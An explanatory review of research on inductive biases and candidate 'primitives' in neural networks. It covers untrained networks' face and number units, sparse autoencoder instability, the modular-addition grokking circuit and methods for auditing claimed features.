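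The same change made almost no difference to networks that used ReLU, a function that replaces negative numbers with 0. This makes sense because multiplying every weight in a simple ReLU network by 8 makes the output larger but doesn't change whether it is above zero. The bias therefore depends on the activation function and the scale of the weights, both of which a designer chooses before training.

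Even at width 8, the simplest rules were about 10²⁵ times as likely as the average rule, but the network still mostly produced complex rules because there are so many more of them. The number of rules with complexity K grows roughly as 2^K. If each one has a probability proportional to 2^(−K), the two effects cancel, and the network is about equally likely to produce a rule of any complexity. If the probability falls only as 2^(−0.9K), the total probability of rules with complexity K grows as 2^(0.1K), so rules of complexity 120 are, as a group, about a thousand times as likely as rules of complexity 20. At width 1, the two effects cancelled almost exactly.

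Mingard and colleagues then trained both kinds of network on 64 of the 128 combinations until they made no errors, and tested them on the other 64. When the target rule was simple, the networks with the stronger bias made far fewer mistakes. They usually learned a rule simpler than the target, whereas the others learned a more complex one. Both did badly on very complex targets. A learner that picked at random among the 2⁶⁴ rules that fitted the training data did no better than chance.

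The researchers also predicted the complexity of the rules that training would find. They multiplied the probability of each complexity under random weights by the chance that rules of that complexity would fit the data. The predictions closely matched the results of training, which suggests that the optimiser added little to the bias in these small networks. Wider weight distributions also led to more errors on handwritten digits and small photographs, but those networks were too large for the full calculation.

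This is good evidence that a bias present at initialisation helps explain why large networks generalise at all. Mingard and colleagues stress that it doesn't explain why one successful design beats another, and they think biases from the optimiser probably account for much of the progress in systems such as GPT-4. A preference for simple rules is a soft bias that applies in the same way whether the inputs stand for pixels, words or symptoms, so it isn't a concept of anything.

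### Units that prefer faces

*Face detection in untrained deep neural networks* (Baek, Song and colleagues, 2021) looked for face-selective units in AlexNet, an image classifier, after giving its convolutional layers random weights. The researchers showed the network 200 grey pictures from each of six classes: faces, scrambled faces, hands, horns, flowers and chairs. They counted a unit as face-selective if its average response to faces was significantly higher than its average response to every other class, with a threshold of p < 0.001. This means that a difference at least that large would occur by chance less than once in a thousand comparisons. They didn't adjust the threshold for the number of units they tested.

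On average, 250 of the 43,264 units in the last convolutional layer passed. Luck is unlikely to explain this, because only about 43 units would pass a single comparison by chance at a threshold of 0.001, and these units had to respond more to faces than to five other classes. They also preferred faces in four sets of new pictures and responded less to scrambled faces than to intact ones, so the preference predicts how they respond to other pictures.

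It's less clear that the preference for faces is remarkable. Each unit has to respond most strongly, on average, to some class, and with random weights that class will be faces for some units and chairs for others. With tens of thousands of units, a strict test can pick out the ones with the widest margins. In one of Baek and colleagues' analyses, 465 units preferred faces, 772 preferred horns and 7 preferred hands. They also tested 1,000 classes of ordinary photographs and found selective units for 39, including gazanias, a kind of daisy. Classes whose pictures formed tighter clusters in the network's responses tended to have more selective units, and the researchers suggest that faces do well because their overall layout is simple.

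To test whether the units could detect faces, Baek and colleagues trained a separate classifier on the network's responses to 40 faces and 40 other pictures, then tested it on pictures they had not used to choose the units or train the classifier. With only the 465 face units as input, the classifier did almost as well as with the whole layer. However, units that preferred one of the other classes worked about as well. A unit that prefers horns, for example, can help to detect faces if faces produce a distinctive level of activity in it. The test shows that the responses contain enough information to separate faces from the other classes, but the classifier learned from labelled examples which responses meant "face".

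### Units that prefer numbers

In *Number detectors spontaneously emerge in a deep neural network*, Nasr, Viswanathan and Nieder (2019) showed patterns of 1 to 30 dots to a network trained only to recognise objects. They reported that some units responded most to a particular number of dots, as some neurons in monkeys' brains do. They interpreted this as a sign that a sense of number can arise from ordinary vision.

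Zhang and Wu (2020), in *On Numerosity of Deep Neural Networks*, reran the analysis and reached the opposite conclusion. The original test used 16 different numbers and three styles of picture, which controlled for properties such as the total area of the dots. There were seven pictures for each combination, 336 in all. A unit counted as number-selective if it met two conditions:

- its response differed significantly between numbers (p < 0.01)
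- its response did not differ significantly between styles, and the effect of number did not differ significantly from one style to another (p > 0.01 for both)

In the trained network, 9.6% of 37,632 units passed. When Zhang and Wu gave the same design random weights, 12.8% passed. With more pictures, the trained network's share fell to about 2% at 20 pictures per combination and to zero at 80. The untrained network's share also fell rapidly. Zhang and Wu concluded that the apparent number units were false positives caused by testing so many units with so few pictures.

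Their figures support a slightly different explanation. If the units' responses were pure noise, about 1% would pass the first condition by chance, whatever the number of pictures. That is far below 9.6%, and it wouldn't fall to zero as the sample grew. The fall must come from the second condition, which a unit passes when the test detects no effect of style. A test with few pictures misses small effects, so it makes units seem less sensitive to style than they are.

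A unit might respond strongly to number but also slightly to the shape of the dots. Changing between two styles might shift its average response by 0.2 times its standard deviation across pictures. A difference is significant at the 0.01 level when it is at least about 2.6 times its standard error, which shrinks as the number of pictures grows.

| Pictures per combination | Pictures in each style | Effect of style, in standard errors | Does the unit pass? |
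|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 112 | 1.5 | yes |
| 20 | 320 | 2.5 | yes, narrowly |
| 80 | 1,280 | 5.1 | no |

The unit's responses stay the same throughout, and only the test's sensitivity to the effect of style has changed. So Zhang and Wu's results show that none of the units responds to number independently of how the dots look, but the units may still carry information about number. The results also seriously weaken the claim that learning to recognise objects produced the number units, since a network with random weights had more of them than the trained network.

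The resemblance to monkey neurons is weak evidence for the same reason. Zhang and Wu found similar response curves in untrained networks. Part of the resemblance also comes from the method. Researchers group units by the number that produces their strongest response and then average their responses, which guarantees a peak at that number. The method doesn't guarantee the gradual decline on either side, but the decline could arise because pictures of 10 and 12 dots look alike.

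Random weights can also produce a peak in a simple way. *Emergence of Emotion Selectivity in Deep Neural Networks* (2024) describes earlier work that attributes number units to weighted sums of units whose activity rises with number and units whose activity falls. If a rising unit's responses to 1, 4 and 16 dots are 1, 4 and 5, and a falling unit's are 5, 4 and 1, a unit that adds them responds with 6, 8 and 6. It responds most to four dots, although neither of its inputs does.

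Other researchers accept that untrained networks contain number units and see them as a possible origin of animals' sense of number. Jang, Kim and colleagues (2020), in *Number-selective units can spontaneously arise in untrained deep neural networks*, reported them in a version of AlexNet whose trained weights they had shuffled. Shuffling keeps the sizes of the trained weights, so this network was not quite the same as one that had never been trained. Nasr and Nieder (2021), in *Spontaneous representation of numerosity zero in a deep neural network*, also found number units before training, but most of them preferred numbers near the ends of the range. Their responses also varied more than those in the trained network, so training had an effect that counting the units would miss.

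Zorzi and Testolin (2018), in *An emergentist perspective on the origin of number sense*, provide a better test because they measured what a network's responses could be used for. Their network had a fixed layer of filters that detected small light or dark spots, followed by a layer with random weights. They trained a final layer to judge which of two pictures contained more objects. In some pairs, the larger set also had larger objects and a greater total area. In others, these cues pointed to the wrong answer. The table shows the results when one set had twice as many objects as the other:

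| | Before learning | After learning |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy when size and area agreed with number | 99% | 97% |
| Accuracy when size and area conflicted with number | 65% | 96% |
| Number-selective units | 108 | 135 |

"Learning" here means training the random layer on unlabelled pictures of objects. The final layer received the same training in both cases. Before learning, the network's responses supported better-than-chance judgements even when the other cues were misleading, so they contained some information about number. But the final layer evidently relied heavily on size and area. Learning removed most of that dependence but produced only a quarter more selective units, so counting these units is a poor way to tell whether a network represents number independently of appearance.

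### Readable features in random language models

The same problem affects sparse autoencoders, which researchers use to find directions in a language model's activations that might correspond to meaningful features. Because there can be tens of thousands of features, researchers often use another language model to describe them and score the descriptions. This model reads passages in which a feature is active and writes a description, such as "words for family members". Researchers then give it passages with certain tokens marked, and it uses the description to judge whether the feature is active on those tokens. A high score means the description predicts when the feature is active.

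In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025), Heap, Lawson and colleagues applied this procedure to Pythia, a family of language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion weights. They compared the trained models with copies saved before training and with copies whose weights they had replaced with random numbers of a similar size. In the largest model, the scores for the trained and random versions overlapped. In the smallest models, the random versions scored lower than the trained ones, so the method can sometimes distinguish the two.

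The features from random models look meaningful because the words they respond to are meaningful. In an untrained language model, each token starts as a random list of numbers that is the same every time the token appears. Later layers mix and transform these lists but preserve some of the differences between them. An autoencoder can then find a direction that is active whenever the text contains "dog". The description "the word dog" is accurate, so it scores highly, although the model has no information about dogs.

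A control by Heap and colleagues supports this explanation. In the trained model, they gave every token a new random list of numbers each time it appeared, so that "dog" no longer had a consistent representation. The scores fell almost to chance. Heap and colleagues also measured how many tokens activated each feature. In the random models, most features responded to one or a few tokens. In the trained model, features in later layers responded to a wider range of tokens, as one would expect of more abstract features.

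A short calculation shows how a random layer can preserve structure in its input. Suppose an activation x combines two directions, d₁ and d₂, with scores z₁ and z₂. Multiplying by a matrix of random weights W gives

Wx = W(z₁d₁ + z₂d₂) = z₁(Wd₁) + z₂(Wd₂).

The layer changes the directions but keeps the scores the same. If only a few scores were above zero before the layer, the same few are above zero afterwards, so an autoencoder may be able to recover them. Real layers also apply functions such as ReLU. In Heap and colleagues' small simulations, random networks sometimes made this structure more pronounced. They leave open whether random language models mainly preserve the structure or add to it.

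Text may be an especially favourable case. Heap and colleagues cite an earlier study of models that process chess games, in which autoencoders found far more meaningful structure in trained models than in random ones. They suggest that a useful chess concept, such as a knight attacking two pieces at once, needn't be as rare or as distinct in the data as a word. They argue that a high average score can't establish that autoencoders find more in trained models, but they don't rule it out.

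### What would make it a concept?

The "dog" feature in a random language model gets its structure from the input, because the text was already divided into tokens and the network only passed on the differences between them. The face units also depend partly on the pictures, since such selective units are common only for classes with a simple, consistent layout. Other properties come from the architecture. Baek and colleagues found that many face units still responded selectively to faces when the faces moved or changed size, which they attribute to convolution, pooling (a step that combines neighbouring responses) and the stacking of layers. The architecture supplies nothing specific to faces, though, since units with the same tolerance for movement can appear for horns.

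A concept also has to contribute to judgements. Nothing in the untrained networks did so until the researchers added a classifier or a final layer and trained it with the right answers. An untrained network's responses can't contain information about a picture that isn't already in the pixels, so random weights can at most make some of that information easier to use. Intervening on a face unit in such a network would change the output, but it couldn't make the network worse at recognising faces, because the network can't recognise them in the first place.

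Baek and colleagues make the more modest claim that random connections could give a developing animal a rough preference for faces, which experience then refines. This is plausible, but their training experiments show that the result depends heavily on the experience. The network's face units became more selective when it was trained with faces as one of the labelled classes. They became less selective when it was trained on pictures without faces, and also when it was trained on the original collection, which contained faces but had no label for them.

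## How can the primitives of a trained model be found?

Researchers can often read a property from a network's activations even though the network makes no use of it. To show that a representation is one of a trained network's primitives, a search has to provide evidence that:

- the network uses it to produce its output
- the network reuses it in different tasks
- the network doesn't build it from simpler representations
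- it recurs when researchers train the same design again from new random weights

A representation that appears in a single training run is weak evidence about what a design tends to learn. It could still be a primitive, since a network could acquire one by accident. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) apply a similar standard to a whole set of units. They call the set canonical if it is unique, complete and atomic (its members don't divide into smaller units).

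### Probes

A probe is a small classifier trained to read a property from a network's activations. Researchers run the network on many labelled inputs, such as sentences marked "French" or "not French", and save one layer's activations x for each. The simplest probe calculates w · x + b and classifies the sentence as French when the result is above zero. Training sets the probe's weights w and the number b, but doesn't change the network's own weights. Researchers then test the probe on new sentences.

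Leask and colleagues mention two well-known results of this research. In 2022, Kenneth Li and colleagues found that a transformer trained only to predict moves in the board game Othello represented the state of the board. In 2023, Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark used probes to read places and dates from a language model's activations.

A probe can find only properties that someone thought to label. Its success shows only that the activations contain enough information to predict the labels. For example, a probe for French might rely on accented letters, and the network might not use the direction that the probe found. Shani points out that researchers still need criteria to distinguish a concept that a model encodes from a property that merely correlates with a probe.

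### Sparse autoencoders

Sparse autoencoders don't need labels. They are based on the superposition hypothesis, which *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) describes as the idea that a network represents more features than a layer has units. A network can do this by giving each feature a direction and using only a few features at a time. This would explain why a single unit often responds to several unrelated things.

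An autoencoder has two parts. The encoder turns an activation x into a long list of scores z, most of which are zero. The decoder multiplies each score by a learned direction d and adds up the results to get a reconstruction x̂:

z = σ(Wx + b)

x̂ = z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + z₃d₃ + ... + c

W, b and c are learned numbers, and σ replaces negative values with zero. In the classic design, training minimises

‖x − x̂‖² + λ(z₁ + z₂ + z₃ + ...).

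The first part, the reconstruction term, is the squared distance between the activation and its reconstruction. The rest is the sparsity term, which penalises large scores, and λ sets its weight.

In a simple example, a layer's activation has two numbers, (1.2, 1.6), and the dictionary has three directions, d₁ = (1, 0), d₂ = (0, 1) and d₃ = (0.6, 0.8). Here λ is 0.1 and c is zero.

| Scores (z₁, z₂, z₃) | Reconstruction | Reconstruction term | Sparsity term | Loss |
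|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0, 0) | (0, 0) | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| (1.2, 1.6, 0) | (1.2, 1.6) | 0 | 0.28 | 0.28 |
| (0, 0, 2) | (1.2, 1.6) | 0 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| (0, 0, 1.95) | (1.17, 1.56) | 0.0025 | 0.195 | 0.1975 |

Using d₃ alone gives a lower loss than combining d₁ and d₂, although both reproduce the activation exactly. The last row has the lowest loss because shrinking the score slightly reduces the penalty by more than it increases the error. Many newer autoencoders avoid this shrinkage by dropping the penalty and keeping only a fixed number of the largest scores, a design called TopK.

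The preference for d₃ is the autoencoder's own inductive bias. The network could have produced (1.2, 1.6) by adding two separate features, and the activation alone would not show this.

### Swapping values between inputs

An intervention tests whether a network uses a representation. Suppose a network adds three numbers, and researchers think one of its internal variables holds the sum of the first two. They run the network on 4, 5 and 6 and save the variable's value, which should stand for 9. Then they run it on 1, 2 and 3, replace the variable's value with the saved one and let the calculation continue. If they are right, the output changes from 6 to 12, because the network now adds 9 and 3.

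This is much stronger evidence than a probe provides, because the hypothesis predicts a specific wrong answer. Repeating the swap in other tasks can also show that the network reuses the variable. Ablation is a cruder intervention that sets a variable to zero or removes a direction from the activations. A drop in performance then shows that the network needs something there, but not what the variable represented.

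### A network that adds on a circle

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) used interventions and a close reading of the weights to work out nearly the whole calculation in a small transformer. The one-layer network learned addition modulo 113 by training on 30% of the possible pairs of numbers. In this kind of addition, numbers wrap around after 112, as hours do on a clock, so 100 + 30 gives 17. Each number entered as an arbitrary symbol, so nothing in the input format showed that 6 comes after 5.

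A clock face illustrates the solution. Each hour is 30 degrees, so 9 o'clock is at 270 degrees, and adding 5 hours turns the hand another 150. The total of 420 degrees is the same position as 60 degrees, or 2 o'clock, so adding the angles needs no separate step for wrapping past 12.

The network represents the angle of a number a by its cosine and sine, cos(wa) and sin(wa), where w = 2πk/113. The whole number k is the frequency, which determines how many times the numbers from 0 to 112 go around the circle. The attention and later units then combine the two inputs according to standard identities:

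cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb)

sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa)cos(wb) + cos(wa)sin(wb)

The last weights compare this combined angle with the angle of every possible answer c:

cos(w(a + b − c)) = cos(w(a + b))cos(wc) + sin(w(a + b))sin(wc)

The result is 1 when c is the right answer and smaller for every other answer. With one frequency, however, some wrong answers score almost as high. The network therefore adds up the cosines for five frequencies: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. Three of them are enough to show how this helps, if they have equal weight:

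| Frequency | Right answer | Answer wrong by 8 | Answer wrong by 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| 35 | 1.00 | −0.99 | 0.96 |
| 52 | 1.00 | −0.42 | −0.65 |
| **Sum** | **3.00** | **−0.41** | **1.30** |

Several measurements support this account of the network. Any list of 113 numbers is a sum of waves of different frequencies, and a Fourier transform measures how much of each wave the list contains. The weights that represent the input numbers contained significant amounts of only six of the 56 possible frequencies, and later parts of the network made significant use of five. Ten directions, a cosine and a sine for each of the five, accounted for almost all of the weights that turn the units' activations into answers. Along those directions, cos(w(a + b)) and sin(w(a + b)) explained between 93% and 98% of the variation in the activations.

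Ablations showed that the network depended on these waves. Removing the ten directions raised its loss from about 0.0000002 to 5.27, worse than the 4.73 it would get by giving all 113 answers the same probability. Keeping only those directions cut the loss in half. Removing all other frequencies from the outputs also improved performance, so the explanation left out mostly noise.

The same work showed that the network memorised its training examples within about 1,400 passes through the data. The circular method then developed gradually, but accuracy on new pairs didn't jump until around 10,000 passes, a delayed kind of generalisation called grokking. A penalty on large weights favoured the circular method over memorisation. Without this or some other form of regularisation, the networks never generalised. So a soft bias in the training procedure helped lead the network to the circular method,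 which nobody had built in.

### Are the sines and cosines primitives?

The sines and cosines of the input numbers fit the definition of a primitive well. The network reads them from a table of learned weights and calculates the combined angle from them, so the combined angle isn't primitive. Reuse is harder to judge in a network that performs only one task.

The natural unit is the plane containing the circle, so the cosine and sine should not be treated as separate primitives. The choice of axes within the plane is arbitrary, because rotating both by the same angle gives two new waves that describe the same circle equally well.

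Nanda and colleagues trained the same design from four other random starts, and every network learned the circular method with different frequencies:

- original network: 14, 35, 41, 42, 52
- new start 1: 2, 9, 19, 31
- new start 2: 40, 44, 53
- new start 3: 31, 45, 49, 52
- new start 4: 17, 32, 42, 51

When researchers retrain the network, it learns the same method but uses a different set of frequencies, and no frequency appears in more than two of the five networks. The frequencies can vary because 113 is prime, so every frequency from 1 to 112 puts the 113 numbers at 113 different points on the circle. Addition works equally well with any of these frequencies, so the task does little to favor one over another.

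The method a network learns for a task depends on its architecture. *Towards Empirical Interpretation of Internal Circuits and Properties in Grokked Transformers* (2024) cites earlier work in which networks without attention learned modular addition without using the trigonometric identities. But *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) found waves and the same identities in an image-generating model that had learned modular addition from pictures. Representing numbers as points on a circle is evidently a good solution for several kinds of network, but it isn't the only one.

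This success may be hard to repeat for language. *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) notes that Fourier transforms are specific to modular addition. Nanda and colleagues had a mathematical tool that suited the task, but nobody has a comparable theory of what a language model's basic units should look like.

### Do the features of large models divide further?

With language models, researchers usually start with a sparse autoencoder, and the dictionary size they choose affects what they find. Leask and colleagues describe an earlier example in which a small autoencoder had one feature for base64, a way of writing computer data as ordinary characters. A larger autoencoder had three features in its place, which responded to letters, digits and encoded text. This is called feature splitting, and a still larger dictionary might split these features again.

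Leask and colleagues compared dictionaries by moving features from one autoencoder to another. They trained eight autoencoders on GPT-2 Small, an early language model, with dictionaries of 768 to 98,304 features. If adding a feature from a larger dictionary to a smaller one improved the reconstruction, the feature probably carried information that the smaller dictionary lacked. If it made the reconstruction worse, the smaller dictionary probably already contained similar information, so the reconstruction now counted it twice.

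A dictionary with 1,536 features had 657 with no close match in a dictionary with 768, including a feature for the phrase "make sure", so small dictionaries are incomplete. But some features in larger dictionaries closely resembled several features in a smaller one, which suggests that they were combinations of those features rather than finer divisions of them.

The sparsity term encourages such combinations. If d₁ in the numerical example means "blue" and d₂ means "square", d₃ can mean "blue square". The autoencoder lowers its loss by using d₃, even if the network processes colour and shape separately. With three colours and three shapes, a large dictionary may contain nine combined features instead of the six simpler ones.

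To look for features that combine simpler ones, Leask and colleagues trained a second autoencoder on the directions in a dictionary of 49,152 features. This autoencoder represented each direction as a sum of about four directions from a new set of 2,304. The direction for "Albert Einstein" split into parts for science, famous people, astronomy, German, electricity and words beginning with a capital E. Given only descriptions of the parts, a language model picked the right original feature out of five 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing.

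This is good evidence that many dictionary features aren't atomic, but it doesn't show that their parts are atomic. The parts accounted for only 55% of the variation among the original directions, and the second autoencoder has its own bias towards sparse descriptions. The fact that the Einstein direction divides neatly also doesn't prove that the language model builds its representation of Einstein from those parts. Showing that would require interventions on the parts. Leask and colleagues say they are uncertain whether canonical units exist.

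### Training the autoencoder again

Another test keeps the dictionary size fixed and changes only the autoencoder's random starting weights. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained two autoencoders on the same activations in the same order. They paired up the features to maximize the average cosine similarity (1 for identical directions, 0 for perpendicular ones), and counted a pair as shared if it met a threshold of 0.7 in both the encoder and the decoder.

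For Pythia 160M, a small language model, the autoencoders shared only 42% of their features. For the much larger Llama 3 8B, with a dictionary of about 131,000 features, they shared 30%. Even across nine autoencoders, about 35% of the Pythia features appeared in only one.

Many of the unshared features were easy to interpret. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of United States Supreme Court cases, and its description predicted its activity well. An interpretable feature therefore may not reappear in another autoencoder, and any one autoencoder is likely to miss some interpretable features.

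The language model didn't change in these experiments, so the differences show that the autoencoder's result is partly arbitrary. They can't show whether a retrained language model would learn different features. Results also varied less between classic autoencoders with a sparsity penalty than between TopK autoencoders, so how much the results vary depends on the type of autoencoder.

Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues measured the instability more precisely in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) by training 96 TopK autoencoders on one layer of GPT-2. They called a feature stable if a similar one appeared in at least 95% of the other autoencoders, and unstable if a similar one appeared in at most 5%. About 52% of features were stable and 10% were unstable. Training one of these autoencoders for longer reduced the unstable share, which levelled off at around 8%.

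Choosing a design involves a trade-off between stability and accuracy. Explained variance is the share of variation in the activations that an autoencoder reproduces.

| Type of autoencoder | Explained variance | Stable features | Unstable features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classic, with a sparsity penalty | 83% | 81% | 0.3% |
| TopK | 89% | 52% | 10% |

(Both use about 60 features at a time.)

Gerasimov and colleagues found that removing stable features damaged the reconstruction and the language model's predictions much more than removing unstable ones, even when they removed four unstable features for every stable one. They used this ratio to make the comparison fair, because unstable features are active less often. Descriptions of unstable features were more likely to mention word fragments, capital letters or punctuation, while stable features more often corresponded to phrases and broader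 groups of meanings.

Stability also distinguished a trained model from a random one. In a GPT-2 with random weights, few features were stable, although many still had high-scoring descriptions, as in Heap and colleagues' experiments. Checking whether features are stable is therefore a useful addition to automatic descriptions.

### Different axes for the same region

Gerasimov and colleagues offer an explanation for the unstable features that resembles the problem with sines and cosines. Several features may lie in a region with fewer dimensions than there are features. Different autoencoders can then find the same region but divide it along different axes, so no single direction recurs.

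They tested this on artificial activations with 100 known features in 32 dimensions. Eighty features pointed in unrelated directions, and the other 20 lay in one plane. The autoencoders recovered nearly all of the 80 every time. Features from the plane reappeared only about 25% of the time and matched the known ones less closely, although the planes themselves were similar across autoencoders. So the proposed mechanism can produce this kind of instability.

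The evidence that this happens in GPT-2 is weaker. Directions from one autoencoder's unstable features described those of another well, but the unstable features' effective number of dimensions was about 60% of the number available in that layer, compared with 80% for the stable features. Agreement on such a large region is much less specific than agreement on a plane in 32 dimensions. Gerasimov and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't shown that every unstable feature arises this way.

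### A privileged set of representations?

The representations that a model can put into words may be better candidates for its primitives. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, July 2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 uses a small set of these representations in many kinds of reasoning.

Their method, the Jacobian lens, finds a direction for each token in the model's vocabulary. It measures how a small change to an activation h in a middle layer affects the model's final activations, at that position in the text and at later ones. It then averages the effect over 1,000 texts:

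J = average of ∂h_final / ∂h

The fraction stands for a table of numbers, each giving how much one final activation changes when one middle activation changes slightly. Multiplying J by the model's output weights gives the average effect on each token's score. The direction for "Spanish" is the one that tends to make the model more likely to produce "Spanish", now or later. Because the effect is averaged, a change that produces the word in only one unusual text has little influence on the result.

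Gurnee and colleagues then swapped concepts. In one experiment, the model read a Spanish passage and the researchers replaced the "Spanish" representation with "French" (described in Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026, *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*). When asked about the language of the passage, the model answered "French". It gave "Bonjour" as the word for "hello" and the franc as the currency before the euro. But when it continued the passage, it kept writing in Spanish.

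This is strong evidence of use and reuse, because a single swap changed the answers to three different questions in the expected way. The result also shows that the model uses other information about the language to continue the text. The verbalizable representations account for less than 10% of the variation in any layer, and suppressing them leaves the model fluent but impairs complex reasoning.

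The concepts the lens finds don't fit the definition of a primitive very well. The lens produces mostly noise in roughly the first third of the model's layers, and recognisable concepts appear only later. Earlier layers presumably build the "Spanish" representation from simpler information about letters and words, so it is better described as a shared format for later reasoning than as a basic unit of the whole calculation.

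The method also can't identify a unique set of primitives. Because the vocabulary has more tokens than the layer has dimensions, many different sums of token directions can produce the same activation. Gurnee and colleagues restrict each sum to a small number of directions, but describe the exact limit as somewhat arbitrary. The basic method misses concepts that take more than one token to name, so the candidates it can find depend on how the designers divided text into tokens.

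The lens would assign a direction to "Spanish" in any model with that token, so finding one again after retraining would prove little. A better test is whether swapping that direction has the same effects in the retrained model. Neel Nanda, who leads language-model interpretability at Google DeepMind, replicated some of the findings on an open-weight model, which suggests that they aren't peculiar to Claude.

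### No unique primitives, or inadequate tools?

The dictionaries may conflict because large models have no unique set of primitives. Just as a plane has no preferred axes, a model may represent many concepts in regions where several sets of directions work equally well. The right level of detail may also depend on the question. "Einstein" could be a useful unit for explaining how a model answers a question about physicists, while its parts could be more useful for explaining something else. Paulo and Belrose similarly treat an autoencoder's features as one useful way to divide up the activations, which researchers can divide further.

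Alternatively, the primitives may exist but current tools miss them. Korznikov and colleagues tested autoencoders on artificial activations made from 3,200 known directions, about 20 of which were active at a time. When some directions were much more common than others, as in real models, four autoencoder designs each explained 71% of the variance, but three of them recovered 7% to 9% of the directions and the best, TopK, recovered 43%. Nearly all the recovered directions were among the most common ones. When all directions were equally common, TopK recovered 99.9% and the other designs almost none.

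So an autoencoder can reconstruct activations fairly well and still miss most of the units that produced them. Paulo and Belrose's explanation for the differences between runs, that training can settle on many different solutions, is also partly about the autoencoder. But the artificial data had a unique set of directions because the researchers built them in, so the experiment can't show that language models have such a set.

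Each explanation could be true of different features. The stable half of the GPT-2 dictionary, which matters most for the model's predictions, suggests that the activations have structure that autoencoders find reliably. But the stable features may not be atomic, since a combination such as "blue square" could also recur in every run. The evidence against a single correct level of detail is stronger, because changing the size of the dictionary changes which features researchers find in the same model.

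Tools that look for planes and larger regions, rather than single directions, may find more that recurs in language models. The modular addition network looks orderly once researchers treat a pair of waves as a unit, but a search for single directions could report a different pair of directions in each run. Researchers would then need to retrain the language models, as Nanda and colleagues did with their small transformers, as well as the tools, and use swapping to check that the recurring regions have the same function in each model.

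## How can a claimed primitive or bias be audited?

A variable can have a convincing label or a high score even when the claim about it is wrong. An audit is a series of tests, each designed to catch a different way the claim could fail. The tests only require a variable that researchers can read and change, so they work for both built-in concepts and directions found in a trained model. Before testing, auditors should write down the claim and the result each test has to reach, because almost any number can look good afterwards.

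### Comparison with a random baseline

Heap and colleagues showed that features from a random language model can get high scores for their descriptions. Korznikov and colleagues kept the language model trained and put the random numbers in the sparse autoencoder. They compared an ordinary autoencoder, which learns both its encoder and its decoder, with three restricted versions:

- frozen decoder: the directions stay random, and only the encoder learns
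- frozen encoder: the weights that determine what each feature responds to stay random, while the directions and the thresholds for becoming active can change
- soft-frozen decoder: each direction can move, but must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting direction

They trained all four on one layer of Gemma 2 2B, a small language model, with 73,728 features each. One measure was explained variance. For probing, they picked the single feature that best separated two classes, such as positive and negative reviews, and tested how well it did so. For editing, they copied feature values from "Tokyo" to "Paris" and checked whether the model then placed Paris in Japan but still gave French as the language spoken there.

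| Autoencoder | Explained variance | Probing | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 85% | 72% | 72% |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 79% | 66% | 73% |
| Frozen decoder | 57% | 69% | 55% |
| Frozen encoder | 48% | 64% | 64% |

Guessing would give 50% on the probing test, so the trained autoencoder is 22 points above chance and the one with random directions is 19 points above. With tens of thousands of features to choose from, some will match a given concept by luck. Descriptions of the soft-frozen features were also 88% accurate, compared with 90% for the trained ones.

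Korznikov and colleagues' claim that the baselines match trained autoencoders is too strong. They base it on the best baseline for each measure, but no single baseline is best on all of them. Across two autoencoder designs and three layers, the trained version was significantly better in all 30 comparisons on explained variance, 21 of 30 on probing and 20 of 30 on editing.

The soft-frozen decoder is also less random than it sounds. Since 0.8² + 0.6² = 1, a direction can keep a similarity of 0.8 with its random start and still reach 0.6 with a meaningful direction. But when the required similarity to the random start was raised to 0.95, which leaves room for only about 0.3 with a meaningful direction, the probing score fell only to 64% and the editing score to 68%. These measures evidently give high scores to autoencoders that have learned little about the right directions.

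One recommendation is to report the gap between the trained version of a system and its baselines for each measure, without combining the gaps into a single verdict. For a concept that designers built in, a suitable baseline would be the same network trained on shuffled labels.

### Use as well as presence

Madsen and colleagues point out that a model may not use the information a probe finds. Suppose a layer has two activations, a and b, and the network's output is 3a. If b is 1 for French text and 0 for other text, a probe can identify French perfectly by reading b, but changing b never affects the output.

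In *Learning Syntax Without Planting Trees*, Ahuja, Balachandran and colleagues (2024) studied a transformer that was learning to turn statements into questions. It could do this by moving either the first auxiliary verb (a word such as "do" or "does") or the main verb's auxiliary to the front of the sentence. Partway through training, the transformer moved the main verb's auxiliary in only 30% of new sentences where the two rules gave different results.

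The researchers then searched for attention heads to switch off, without changing any of the other weights. Switching off one set of heads made the network follow the main-verb rule every time, and switching off another made it always follow the first-auxiliary rule. The same search failed in networks with random weights, so the search did not create the rules. An auditor who found only the first set could easily conclude that the intact network formed questions by the main-verb rule, when it mostly didn't.

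Auditors should test whether a network uses a claimed primitive by swapping values in the intact network, and they should compare the result with a random baseline. In a later layer of Gemma, a fully trained autoencoder scored 51% on editing and the random baselines scored between 49% and 51%, so the editing test provided almost no evidence about whether the autoencoder's features were meaningful.

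### Accuracy of the label

A variable's label can be incomplete, as with the "sports" variable that also encodes gender. Auditors can test for this leakage by comparing the variable's values in sports articles about men with its values in sports articles about women. If the values differ, the variable has leakage. Checking whether the variable predicts gender across all articles isn't enough, because if most sports articles in the collection are about men, even a perfect sports variable would predict gender to some extent.

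Debole, Passerini and colleagues (2026), in *Concepts Worth Having*, distinguish a concept's accuracy from its disentanglement, or how free it is of unwanted information about other concepts. Improving accuracy often improves disentanglement, but not always. They also measure calibration. If the scores for "red" are well calibrated, about 80% of the pictures that score 0.8 should show something red.

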